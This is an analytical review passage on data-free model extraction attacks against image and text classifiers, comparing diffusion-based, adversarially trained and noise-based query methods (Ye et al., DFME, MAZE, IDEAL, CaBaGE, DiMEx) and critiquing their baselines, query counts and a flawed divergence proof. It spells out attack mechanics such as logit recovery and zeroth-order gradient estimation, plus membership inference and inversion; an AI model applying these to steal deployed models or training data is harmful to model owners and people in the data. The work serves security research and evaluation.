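PET has no comparison with random queries. Ye and colleagues left out the attacker with training data because the dataset was too small for that attack to work well, and they do not give the target's accuracy. Two models that agree on 88.3% of inputs can differ in accuracy by at most 11.7 points, so the target's accuracy was between 74.4% and 97.8%. That range is too wide to tell how well the surrogate copied the target, which may have been very good or mediocre.

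### The generator without the noise

The full attack differs from random search in more than its use of a generator, since random search has no noise step and apparently no filter. Ye and colleagues also ran their attack without the noise step, but they did not set those results beside the random ones. The next table does so, with the generator alone first in each pair:

| Dataset | Surrogate accuracy | Agreement | Membership accuracy | Members found at 1% false positives | Reconstruction error |
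|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.9% / 60.7% | 96.2% / 61.5% | 51.4% / 53.3% | 0.7% / 0.4% | 0.28 / 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.2% / 38.3% | 68.0% / 37.6% | 33.6% / 42.8% | 2.3% / 0.8% | 0.52 / 0.57 |
| SkinCancer | 81.6% / 82.3% | 80.4% / 83.8% | 54.1% / 57.0% | 2.3% / 2.9% | 0.54 / 0.22 |
| BBCNews | 79.4% / 74.8% | 79.1% / 75.6% | 51.7% / 60.2% | 2.6% / 1.0% | 1.32 / 1.47 |
| IMDB | 72.8% / 62.4% | 71.4% / 60.9% | 53.4% / 50.6% | 1.9% / 1.3% | 1.41 / 1.61 |

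For extraction, the generator alone still beats random queries on four tasks. It accounts for 35 of the full attack's 37-point lead on MNIST and 29 of 44 points on CIFAR-10, but only 10 of 18 points on IMDB and 5 of 12 on BBCNews. It accounts for none of the lead on SkinCancer.

The difference in accuracy on SkinCancer is too small to show that noise works better. With 1,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 1.2 points on each figure. The full attack's accuracy also varies by two or three points between tables in the paper, from 80.6% to 82.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.9% to 80.6% on IMDB. Noise has a clearer lead in agreement, at 3.4 points, but it is safest to treat the result as a tie. Even a tie means the generator gave no advantage on this task. One possible reason is that SkinCancer is the only specialised image task of the five, and Stable Diffusion is probably much worse at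 generating melanomas than trucks. Another is that the task may be easy to learn from noise, perhaps because colour alone separates many of the cases.

Generated queries find more members than random queries at a 1% false-positive rate on four of the five datasets. Random queries give higher membership accuracy on four of the five, which looks like a serious problem for the claim that generated queries are more informative. But accuracy deserves less weight here because averages can mislead in this attack. All of these attacks find less than 3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while guessing would find 1%.

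The noise step is also a random search, but it draws points around a generated image, while the random attacker draws them from the whole space of images. For CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues list 250 generated images and 6,000 noisy copies per class, or 2,500 and 60,000 across the ten classes, so about 96% of the attack's queries were random perturbations. Speed is one reason to work this way, since generating the 2,500 images took about ten hours, or 14 seconds each, while a noisy copy took a fifth of a second.

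The number of generated examples still affected accuracy. When Ye and colleagues increased it from 150 to 300 images per class, while keeping the noise step, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 surrogate rose from 71.5% to 82.3%. On IMDB, increasing it from 50 to 200 reviews per class raised accuracy from 71.3% to 80.6%. The generated starting points therefore influenced accuracy more than their share of the queries would suggest, unless the number of noisy copies grew with them, which the paper does not specify.

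### Unequal or unknown query counts

The appendix lists the number of generated and augmented samples per class for each dataset. Across all classes, the totals are 62,500 for CIFAR-10, 51,000 for MNIST, 11,000 each for SkinCancer and BBCNews, and 2,200 for IMDB. The CIFAR-10 total exceeds the 60,000 images in the dataset itself. The number of queries was higher than these totals because the target also labeled images that the attacker discarded.

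No query count is given for the random attacker, so there is no evidence that the comparison meets the main condition for a fair test, an equal query budget. The direction of any bias is also unknown. If the random attacker sent 62,500 noise images, the generator alone beat it on CIFAR-10 with a twenty-fifth as many retained queries, which would be impressive. If it sent 2,500, some of the full attack's lead may come from having more data.

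Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and recommend that researchers state every attack's query budget and test each component separately. Which method looks good can depend on the budget. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), two attacks that train a generator from scratch did little better than guessing when limited to 5,000 queries, and their images still looked like noise. In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) report 52.1% agreement on house numbers, with a stated budget of 2,000 queries, for an attack that searches the latent space of Stable Diffusion. Their attack also adds slightly altered versions of each promising latent code, so it combines the generator with local random search, much as Ye and colleagues do.

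### How much the target taught the surrogate

A larger difficulty is that every image that reaches the surrogate carries a label the attacker could have assigned without querying the target. The attacker keeps a generated cat only if the target classifies it as a cat, and keeps a noisy copy only if the target still does so. Ye and colleagues state that their extraction attack relies only on hard labels, so the target affects the surrogate only through which images the attacker discards and how much noise the copies contain.

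The discarded images would have been the most useful for copying the target. If the target labels a generated cat as a dog, the attacker learns something that was not in the prompt. Ye and colleagues argue that leaving such images out still transfers the target's biases to the surrogate. It may to some extent, but training on those images with the target's own labels would transfer them much more directly.

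Most of the surrogate's ability may have come from the generator, which could already produce images of cats. The paper lacks the obvious control, which is to train a classifier on the generated images, with the prompts as labels and ordinary random noise added, without ever querying the target. This control matters for the comparison because noise images contain no information about cats, so everything the random attacker's surrogate learned about them came from the target's outputs (or from the surrogate's initial weights, if it was pretrained).

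The published figures allow a rough check of how much a surrogate copied the target rather than learning the task. Its agreement with the target minus its accuracy equals the share of inputs on which it repeats the target's mistake, minus the share on which it is right and the target is wrong. A perfect copy of the CIFAR-10 target would score 11.3 points, the target's whole error rate. The surrogate trained on generated queries scored 1.1, and the one trained on the target's own data scored 4.1. On SkinCancer, the surrogate trained on generated queries scored −0.9, so it was right where the target was wrong more often than it repeated the target's mistakes. These scores suggest that the surrogates trained on generated queries learned the task more than they learned the target, but don't prove it, because models that never interact also share some mistakes.

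The attacker would still have a working classifier, but it would be wrong to conclude that all the information behind the 82.6% accuracy came from the target's answers to generated queries.

### Membership scores that are hard to interpret

The AUCs for membership inference are all close to 0.5, the value for guessing, even for the full attack. This does not fit well with the accuracies. On CIFAR-10, for example, the full attack had an accuracy of 72.6% but an AUC of 0.54. If a higher score always means a higher chance of membership, the AUC must be at least as high as the balanced accuracy. The gap might come from scores that rank the examples badly or from a test set with unequal numbers of members and non-members. Ye and colleagues do not report how many of each they used.

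The generator's 33.6% accuracy when used alone on CIFAR-10 is even stranger. Membership is a yes-or-no question, so reversing every answer would raise its accuracy to 66.4%. Reversing the random attacker's answers would give 57.2%, which puts the generator ahead. An attacker without known members could not tell that the answers needed reversing, but because reversing them changes which attack is ahead, the CIFAR-10 result is little evidence of which queries were more informative. Without CIFAR-10, random queries lead on three of the four remaining datasets. The only substantial lead is on BBCNews, at 60.2% against 51.7%, and the other two are three points or less.

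The number of shadow models was a bigger constraint on this attack. When Ye and colleagues used 256 instead of one on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.74, and the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 3.2% to 24.7%. The attacker with real training data had found only 3.5% with one shadow model, so generated data can support a strong membership attack. The paper compares generated and random queries only with one shadow model, so it is unknown whether random queries could do as well with 256.

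### Reconstructions that contain too much

The inversion results for images are plausible, although an attacker can get a low error while recovering very little. On SkinCancer, the random attacker's error of 0.220 was close to the full attack's 0.174 and far below the 0.54 of the generator alone. Yet the target put only 51.2% of the random attacker's reconstructions in the right class, about the rate expected from guessing between two classes. A network trained on pixel noise will tend to output an even grey, since that is the average of its training images. Pixel by pixel, this grey may be fairly close to a photograph of skin while showing nothing of the lesion.

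The text results are harder to believe. The IMDB target has two classes whose probabilities sum to one, so its confidence vector contains only one free number, which holds at most 32 bits at ordinary precision. Ye and colleagues report that the inversion model used this number to recover 21 words of a review of a zombie film, most of them correct and in the right order. Encoding 21 words would take 42 bits even at two bits per word, which is very low for English.

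The random attacker's reconstruction of the same review begins with the original's first five words, "If the crew behind zombie", and then turns into nonsense. A network trained on random words could not have recovered that opening from one probability. Perhaps the network, which outputs one word at a time, received some of the original text as it went, but the paper's description of the attack does not include such a step. Until someone explains these examples, the inversion scores for BBCNews and IMDB are poor evidence for either kind of query.

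### The argument for the filter

Ye and colleagues also offer a proof that the filter brings the generated data closer to the target's training data. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write P for the distribution of the real data and G for that of the generated data:

$$D(P\,\|\,G)=\int P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{G(x)}\,dx$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows when G gives low probability to inputs that are common under P. It is infinite if G gives zero probability to a region where P gives any, because the ratio inside the logarithm is then infinite.

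The filter creates regions of exactly this kind. Let R be the set of inputs that it removes, K the set that it keeps, and ρ the share of generated data in R. After filtering, the generated distribution G′ is zero on R, and on K it equals G/(1−ρ), because the remaining probabilities have to sum to one again. If the divergence was finite beforehand, the change is

$$D(P\,\|\,G)-D(P\,\|\,G') = P(K)\,\log\frac{1}{1-\rho} \;+\; \int_R P(x)\,\log\frac{G'(x)}{G(x)}\,dx$$

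The first term, the improvement that the proof relies on, is positive. The second term contains the logarithm of zero. If real data have any probability in R, this term is minus infinity, and the filter makes a finite divergence infinite.

The published proof avoids this outcome by omitting the filtered distribution from the integral over R. This leaves the integral of P log(P/G), which the proof then drops, treating it as a KL divergence, which is never negative. But this integral covers only part of the space, so it is not a KL divergence and can be negative. For example, it is negative if G is larger than P throughout R, which is the situation that would justify a filter.

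The conclusion holds if real data never fall in R, in which case the gain is exactly log(1/(1−ρ)), or about 0.014 bits if the filter removes 1% of the generated data. However, R consists of inputs whose confidence vectors from the target are unusual for their class, and real data almost certainly include some. The CIFAR-10 target gets 11.3% of its test images wrong, so its output must be ambiguous for a fair number of real photographs. The theory section's guarantee for covariate shift fails for the same reason. It depends on the largest ratio of real to query probability, which the filter makes infinite.

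A weaker claim can still hold under a measure that tolerates gaps, such as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of inputs. Suppose that real and generated data differ only in how often they fall in R. If real data fall there 1% of the time and generated data 5%, removing R from the generated data reduces the distance from four percentage points to one. If real data fall there 4% of the time instead, removing R increases the distance from one point to four. Under this assumption, the filter helps only if inputs in R are more than twice as common in generated data as in real data.

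Ye and colleagues support their proof with plots of CIFAR-10 data in which the classes form cleaner clusters after filtering. Removing outliers makes any clusters look cleaner, whether or not it brings them closer to the real data. Running the attack without the filter would be a better test, but the paper does not include one.

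## Experiments with generators trained against the target

An adversarially trained generator starts from random weights, unlike the Stable Diffusion model used by Ye and colleagues, which could already generate recognizable images before the first query. Any advantage the adversarially trained generator gains over random queries therefore has to come from its architecture and the target's answers. Attacks of this kind test whether a generator helps without prior knowledge of real images, and they show how many queries it needs to do so.

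### A game between surrogate and generator

The usual baseline is DFME, the attack that Truong and colleagues introduced. Write f for the target, g for the surrogate and G for the generator, which turns a random code z into an image G(z). A loss L measures how far apart the outputs of target and surrogate are, and the surrogate and the generator pull it in opposite directions:

$$\min_{g}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L\big(f(G(z)),\,g(G(z))\big)\big]$$

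The attacker updates the generator and the surrogate in turn. Once the surrogate matches the target on one kind of image, the generator has to produce a different kind.

The obvious choice for L is the KL divergence between the two confidence vectors. Its slope flattens as the surrogate approaches the target, however, and the generator learns from that slope. Truong and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between the raw class scores, called logits:

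$$L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}|v_i(x)-s_i(x)|$$

Here v is the target's logits, s is the surrogate's logits, and K is the number of classes. The slope of an absolute difference stays the same as the difference shrinks. With 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 target, the surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy with this loss and 76.7% with KL divergence.

The target returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits from them. Taking the logarithm of the probability $p_i$ gives

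$$\log p_i = v_i - \log\sum_{j} e^{v_j}$$

The last term is the same for every class, so subtracting the average log-probability removes it and leaves $v_i$ minus the average logit. In the three network architectures that Truong and colleagues checked, the average logit was almost exactly zero, so this recovers the logits almost perfectly. Without the subtraction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.2%. The method needs precise probabilities, because a service that rounds to whole percentages will return 0% for many classes, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

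### Estimating the generator's gradient

To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how L would change if each pixel changed slightly, which depends on the target's hidden weights. DFME estimates this with forward differences. The attacker queries an image x, moves it a tiny step ε in a random direction u, queries it again and compares the losses. Averaged over m directions, the estimate is

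$$\hat\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

where d is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The attacker knows the generator's own weights, so ordinary backpropagation can turn this estimate for the pixels into an update for the generator. Applying forward differences directly to the generator's millions of weights would take far more queries.

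An image used to train the generator costs m + 1 queries, while one used to train the surrogate costs a single query. If each round has $n_G$ generator steps and $n_S$ surrogate steps, the share of the budget left for the surrogate is

$$r=\frac{n_S}{n_S+(m+1)\,n_G}$$

With $n_S=5$ and $n_G=1$, the share of queries used to train the surrogate, r, is 5/7 (71%) for m = 1 and 5/16 (31%) for m = 10. Out of 20 million queries, that is 14.3 million and 6.25 million, respectively.

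Estimating the gradient more accurately doubled the number of queries the surrogate needed to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 10 million with m = 1 to 20 million with m = 10. Multiplying these totals by r gives about 7.2 million queries used to train the surrogate in the first case and 6.3 million in the second. The more accurate gradient therefore reduced surrogate queries by roughly a million but added about 11 million generator queries.

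With m = 1 the estimate is crude, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient (the cosine of the angle between them averages about 0.014, where 1 is a perfect match). But the attacker can still use the sign of the measured difference to tell which way is uphill. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half of the time, the surrogate never exceeded 20% accuracy. The generator had the same architecture and lacked only a consistent direction of search, so this is good evidence that DFME's gain comes from adaptive search. Realism can't explain the gain, since images generated late in the CIFAR-10 attack did not resemble the training photographs.

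### What twenty million queries buy

DFME reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.5% for the target. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it reached 95.2% with 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the target. Random inputs gave 10.0% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, and 84.1% on SVHN. Truong and colleagues do not say how many random inputs they used, so the size of DFME's lead for the same number of queries is uncertain.

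Real photographs of roughly the right kind matched or beat DFME with far fewer queries. In their tests with other image collections, Truong and colleagues used at most 50,000 distinct images. Against the CIFAR-10 target, CIFAR-100 photographs gave 93.5%, five points more than DFME, with one four-hundredth of the queries. House numbers and handwritten digits did far worse than DFME. Against the SVHN target, 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs gave 96.0%, slightly more than DFME achieved with 2 million queries. Training a generator from scratch is therefore worthwhile only for an attacker who can't get suitable images.

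The SVHN target was easy to copy with almost any set of queries. The copy reached 89.5% accuracy when the queries were handwritten digits and 96.1% when they were house numbers from only five of the ten classes. Truong and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs queries close to the training data only if the target's task is complex.

A target's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is too complex to copy with noise. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) attacked a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign that was 97.4% accurate, and noise produced a surrogate with 18.6% accuracy. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) attacked a classifier that sorted celebrity portraits into eight groups by sex, smile and open mouth. That classifier was only 76.9% accurate, but noise produced a surrogate with 70.6% accuracy. A more promising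 guide is how close the target's internal features for noise are to its features for real data. Liu and colleagues plotted these features in two dimensions and found that noise lay apart from the real data for CIFAR-10 but fairly close to it for SVHN. Such plots distort distances, so this is only suggestive.

### MAZE and a failed reproduction

MAZE appeared at about the same time as DFME and plays the same game. It uses KL divergence and ten gradient directions, and it also retrains the surrogate on stored answers, which costs no queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average. Each round sends 2,048 queries, so the standard budget of 30 million pays for about 14,600 rounds. Kariyappa and colleagues compared it with uniform pixel noise:

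| Target's task | Target | MAZE | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 91.0% | 82.9% | 37.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.3% | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.4% | 88.3% | 18.6% |
| Photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 92.3% | 89.9% | 10.0% |

They do not state how many noise images they sent. The gaps outside SVHN are so wide that more noise images probably would not have closed them.

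Truong and colleagues could not reproduce MAZE's CIFAR-10 result. Their best attempt reached 45.6%, and they report that Kariyappa's team declined to share its code. Their reproduction also used 20 million queries instead of 30 million and attacked a different network. The choice of loss is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because DFME with KL divergence still reached 76.7%. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu later listed 45.6% as MAZE's accuracy in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, although that figure comes from the failed reproduction. The dispute matters little for the comparison with noise, because even 45.6% is far above 10%. Liu and colleagues reproduced DFME's result more closely, getting 86.9% compared with the original 88.1%.

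Kariyappa and colleagues also measured how much a small amount of real data helps the attacker. They gave the attacker 100 images from the target's training set and added a reward for generated images that resembled them. The attacker then needed 10 million queries instead of 30 million to reach 90% of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 1.25 million instead of 30 million on traffic signs. Without the real images, the attacker had evidently used a large share of its traffic-sign queries to learn roughly what the signs look like.

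### Noise with the same budget

Liu and colleagues ran the fairest of these comparisons with random search. They used the same number of queries for noise as for the generators, with the same target, output format and surrogate, and counted DFME's gradient queries towards its total. With 20 million queries each, the surrogate reached 32.8% with noise and 86.9% with DFME on CIFAR-10, and 70.6% with noise and 75.0% with DFME on the portraits. DFME's lead thus fell from 54 points to about 4 when only the task changed. On SVHN, the surrogate reached 80.8% with 2 million noise queries, which is consistent with the other two groups' results.

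On CIFAR-10, DFME scored higher than noise with all six surrogate architectures. Noise gave between 19.1% and 32.8%, and DFME between 69.9% and 88.3%. The noise figures vary widely between studies, from 10.0% for Kariyappa's and Truong's teams to 38.3% for Ye and colleagues, so any single noise baseline for CIFAR-10 is somewhat suspect.

In the CIFAR-10 attacks, training took 46 minutes with noise and 64 minutes with DFME. This difference would matter little to an attacker who pays per query.

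Liu and colleagues argue that the diversity of the target's answers is what matters most. They measured it as the entropy of the target's predictions, using natural logarithms, so that ten equally common classes give 2.30:

| Queries to a CIFAR-10 target | Entropy | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| House numbers | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
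| Generator trained for diversity | 1.95 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Real faces were worse queries than random noise, so realism alone does not make a query effective. The target's answers to noise had an entropy equivalent to about 3.3 equally common classes, so they were far from being nearly all the same.

The attacker trains the generator in the fourth row only to produce batches that the surrogate spreads evenly over the classes, not to search for disagreement. This training takes no queries, because the surrogate supplies the predictions, yet the generator matched DFME. The target still guides the search indirectly, because the surrogate was trained on its outputs.

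Six rows are weak evidence for a general law, and diversity cannot be the only factor. A few near-copies per class would also score 2.30. Liu and colleagues acknowledge an exception, DFME, whose images had comparatively low entropy but still produced a good surrogate. They suggest that difficult images can make up for a lack of diversity.

The generator's architecture also contributed to the attack. When Liu and colleagues removed its convolutional layers, which build an image out of local patterns, and kept only linear ones, the attack did no better than noise, even though the generator was still trained for diversity. DFME's generator had convolutional layers but no consistent direction of search, and it achieved very little. Convolution and a consistent direction of search both seem necessary, but it is unclear how well spatially correlated noise would work without any training.

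### When the target returns only a label

The gradient estimate fails when the target returns only hard labels. A step of ε = 0.001 almost never moves an image across a decision boundary, so the target's label stays the same. Any change in the loss then comes from the surrogate, whose gradient the attacker can compute without querying the target. The attacker would use m + 1 queries per image and learn almost nothing about which way to move it.

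The common response is to use the surrogate in place of the target when training the generator. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) describes this as the approach of many later attacks. Excluding any queries used for setup, this approach raises r to 1, because every query now trains the surrogate. However, an untrained surrogate approximates the target poorly, so the attacker needs some way to get started.

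Sanyal and colleagues' attack, DFMS-HL, first trains a GAN on 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles. The attacker then rewards the generator for staying close to these pictures and for diversity, meaning that its images are spread over the surrogate's classes. With 8 million hard labels, the surrogate reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Three of the ten classes hardly ever appeared among the images before the diversity reward took effect, and the reward added about six points of accuracy.

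The drawings are a form of prior knowledge, though they are easy to obtain. When the attacker replaced them with photographs from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy rose to 92.1%. Against a target with 100 classes and 78.5% accuracy, the drawings gave 43.6%, while CIFAR-10 photographs gave 72.8%. Prior knowledge helped much more on this harder task. The published comparisons don't include a surrogate trained on the drawings alone, so we can't tell from them how much of the 84.5% came from the search.

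*IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) seemed to have solved the problem of needing too many queries. It trains a new generator in every round to make images that the surrogate classifies confidently and that are spread evenly across the classes, and it sends each image to the target once. With a stated budget of 250,000 hard labels, it reported 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.9% for DFME. In a separate test with 200,000 queries, it reported beating DFME with a fiftieth of DFME's budget.

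In *CaBaGE*, Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that IDEAL's published code sends the target several altered versions of each image, while the paper counts them as a single query. The true number of queries was twice the stated number for most datasets and 162 times the stated number for the CIFAR datasets. At 162 times, a stated budget of 250,000 queries becomes about 40 million, twice DFME's usual budget. By the same multiplier, the reported "fiftieth" of DFME's queries would be more than three times as many as DFME had.

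Rosenthal and colleagues reran IDEAL without the altered images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 20.4%. This correction may be slightly harsh, because an attacker could alter images and reuse the original label without another query. But the result shows that an uncounted augmentation step can fully account for a generator's apparent advantage. On SVHN, where the code had only doubled the query budget, accuracy still fell from 87.7% to 72.6%.

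CaBaGE, Rosenthal and colleagues' own attack, trains two surrogates and eight generators, and rewards the generators for images on which the surrogates disagree. If two surrogates choose different classes, at least one of them differs from the target, so the answer is bound to correct something. Freund and colleagues studied the same principle as query by committee. The attacker doesn't even need to know how many classes the target has. The following figures are for CIFAR-10 with hard labels:

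| Attack | Queries | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IDEAL, corrected | 250,000 | 20.4% |
| DisGUIDE, an earlier attack by Rosenthal's group | 250,000 | 18.1% |
| CaBaGE | 250,000 | 26.0% |
| DFMS-HL with drawings | 8 million | 84.5% |
| DisGUIDE | 8 million | 87.9% |
| CaBaGE | 8 million | 89.3% |

None of the attacks in this table uses queries to estimate gradients, yet those limited to 250,000 queries still do badly. Gradient estimation is therefore only part of the reason that attacks with generators need so many queries. When the generator starts from scratch, the surrogate needs millions of the target's answers before it can classify photographs, because it has to learn from images that look nothing like them.

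On an easier task such as SVHN, a generator may lose its advantage over noise at a low query budget. With 100,000 hard labels, CaBaGE reached between 76.0% and 84.1% on three SVHN targets, while noise reached between 77.7% and 84.1% in the experiments of Kariyappa, Truong and Liu. The comparison favours noise, because those noise attacks received confidence vectors and Liu's used 2 million queries. Still, these results don't show that training a generator is worthwhile for SVHN at 100,000 queries. It clearly is with 2 million queries and confidence vectors, where DFME reached 95.2%.

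### Better questions or better use of the answers

Some of the progress since DFME has little to do with choosing queries. Rosenthal and colleagues changed DisGUIDE only by retraining the surrogates on 12 batches of stored answers per round instead of 3. With 25,000 queries to a handwritten-digit classifier, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 74.1%. For one SVHN target, it rose from 19.4% to 64.0%. The number of queries was the same, so most of the gain probably came from extracting more usable information from each answer, although better surrogates also steer the generator better.

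Their test of query selection supports the same conclusion. CaBaGE generates 1,000 images at a time and sends the target the 250 that are best balanced over the classes and cause the most disagreement. This selection step is the part of the attack that most directly targets informative queries. Adding it to the other components raised accuracy in 7 of 13 settings and lowered it in 6, mostly by small amounts. Rosenthal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it helps, and the full attack did beat the baseline in most settings. The selection step may add little because the generators are already trained to produce images that cause disagreement.

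*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called DFHL-RS that generates images near the decision boundary and reuses them, so the attacker needs fewer new hard labels. The survey also reports that this style of attack has spread to language models. Lion, for example, uses a feedback loop to write instructions that are hard for the surrogate, with a total of 70,000 queries.

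### Starting from a diffusion model

A pretrained diffusion model can already generate realistic images, so the attacker doesn't have to learn how to produce them. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* describes the simplest use of one, in which the attacker sends each synthetic image to the target once, keeps the hard label, and trains the surrogate on the labelled images. Every query therefore provides training data for the surrogate.

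Thesia and Suthar add a search. DiMEx looks for codes in Stable Diffusion's latent space whose images leave the target most uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its confidence vector. They compared agreement at three budgets, with hard labels. DiMEx comes first in each pair and DFME second:

| Target's task | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% / 35.6% | 81.5% / 75.2% | 92.4% / 94.1% |
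| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% / 25.1% | 68.9% / 62.3% | 83.1% / 85.2% |
| STL-10, larger photographs in ten classes | 45.2% / 12.4% | 71.4% / 35.6% | 80.8% / 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% / 5.0% | 45.0% / 18.0% | 59.4% / 40.0% |

If the results are taken at face value, the pretrained generator starts well ahead of DFME, which catches up by 100,000 queries on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but not on the other two tasks. An early lead is expected because a generator trained from scratch wastes its early queries, and its disadvantage lasts longer with larger images or more classes.

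The figures in the DFME column are hard to accept, though. With Truong and colleagues' standard settings, one round of DFME uses 256 × 7 = 1,792 queries, so 2,000 queries allow only one update of the generator and 100,000 allow about 56. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries, with full confidence vectors, to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% agreement after 100,000 queries with hard labels. Zhang and colleagues got 37.9% accuracy from DFME with 250,000 queries. If the other groups' figures are right, a generator trained from scratch should catch up with a diffusion model only after millions of queries, if at all.

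A hard label amounts to a probability of 100% for one class, so its entropy is always zero and DiMEx's search, as described, would have no signal to guide it. DiMEx's lead at 2,000 hard labels may therefore come from what Stable Diffusion learned about images and from the slight variations around each code, with the search contributing little. Thesia and Suthar name random noise as a baseline but give no figures for it, so the experiment doesn't show how far either generator was ahead of random queries.

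Such conflicts between papers are common. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed how researchers evaluate these attacks and found that only a small fraction of earlier attacks can be compared with one another. *Attackers Can Do Better*, also by Oliynyk and colleagues, reports that targets with better performance allow copies with higher agreement. The CIFAR-10 targets in this literature range from about 80% to 96% accuracy, so an attack can look stronger because researchers tested it on a better target, whatever queries it used.

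### Costs outside the query budget

The stated budgets exclude the queries used for tuning. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this about their own budgets, and also that accuracy can be sensitive to the settings. Researchers can tune an attack by checking the surrogate on real test images, which an attacker without data does not have. If the attacker needed ten trial runs to find settings that work, DFME would need 200 million queries instead of 20 million, unless answers from one trial could be reused in others.

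Rosenthal and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by fixing most settings in advance, but they still chose learning rates based on the surrogate's architecture and the query budget, and they warn that their choices may not carry over to new datasets. Adversarial training can also be unstable, so that the surrogate gets worse as the attack goes on. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* proposes MetaDFME, a method designed to keep performance stable throughout. Stability matters a lot to an attacker who can't measure the surrogate's accuracy and so doesn't know when to stop.

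Attackers who use random noise also lack a realistic test set, but they have fewer settings to get wrong because they have no generator to train. An attacker with a pretrained generator is better off than one who uses noise or trains a generator against the target, because they can set aside some generated pictures of cats and trucks, with the target's labels, as a rough test set.

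## Experiments with structured noise and no learned generator

Unlike pixel noise, a generator's images contain edges, shapes and neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and they may also resemble real photographs. Structured noise, which comes from a fixed rule, has this kind of structure but does not resemble photographs. If it works nearly as well as generated images, most of the generator's advantage over pixel noise comes from simple structure that a short program can produce.

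Much of the evidence comes from research on knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains one network, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. This resembles model extraction, with the original network as the target and the copy as the surrogate. But the developer usually controls the original and may use its internal features or gradients as well as its outputs. Each experiment's relevance to black-box attacks therefore depends on the access it assumed.

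### Black-and-white static

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, tried to copy small image classifiers using only noise. They knew the target's architecture, received full confidence vectors and set no limit on queries. They sent 600,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, in which every pixel was either black or white. The chance of a white pixel was 1% in the first tenth of the images, 11% in the next, and so on up to 91%. When training the surrogate, they gave extra weight to the classes the target had rarely chosen.

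| Target's task | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Noise images in the rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.0% | 95.9% | 198 |
| Handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 94.8% | 81.2% | 272 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 92.2% | 75.3% | 12 |
| Letters A to J in many typefaces (notMNIST) | 88.6% | 10.5% | 3,950 |

Even these images had a little structure. Some batches had more white pixels than others, so a white pixel made the other pixels in the same image more likely to be white. Across the collection, any two pixels in an image had a correlation of about 0.33. The images also ranged from almost black to almost white, unlike uniform noise.

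The results are hard to explain by the entropy of the labels alone. The notMNIST target gave the most balanced labels of the four, but its surrogate classified nearly every letter as an "e" and did no better than guessing. The Fashion-MNIST surrogate classified three quarters of the clothing correctly, even though its target had put only 12 of the 600,000 images in the rarest class, sneakers.

Three details explain part of the puzzle. The Fashion-MNIST surrogate did fail on sneakers, classifying most shoes as sandals. Missing every sneaker and every ankle boot would lower accuracy by about 18 points, enough to explain the whole gap between target and surrogate. The surrogate also learned from confidence vectors, so it received a probability for "sneaker" with all 600,000 images, and the entropy limit for hard labels did not apply. The notMNIST labels were balanced only by comparison, since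 the rarest letter got 0.7% of the images and an even split would have given it 10%.

The failure on notMNIST is harder to dismiss. Covariate shift is a plausible cause, as the surrogate may have matched the target on noise without learning anything that carried over to letters. Roberts and colleagues do not report how well the two models agreed on noise, so the surrogate may instead have failed to match the target even there.

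Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, tested class balance more cleanly, with access to the target's full confidence vectors. They kept the type of noise fixed and changed only which images they used, discarding those from classes that already had enough. Balancing raised the surrogate's accuracy from 81.6% to 92.9% on MNIST, from 33.5% to 70.2% on Fashion-MNIST and from 14.4% to 31.3% on CIFAR-10. But computer-drawn scenes of simple solid objects reached 36.6% on CIFAR-10 without balancing, which suggests that structure helped more than balance on this harder task.

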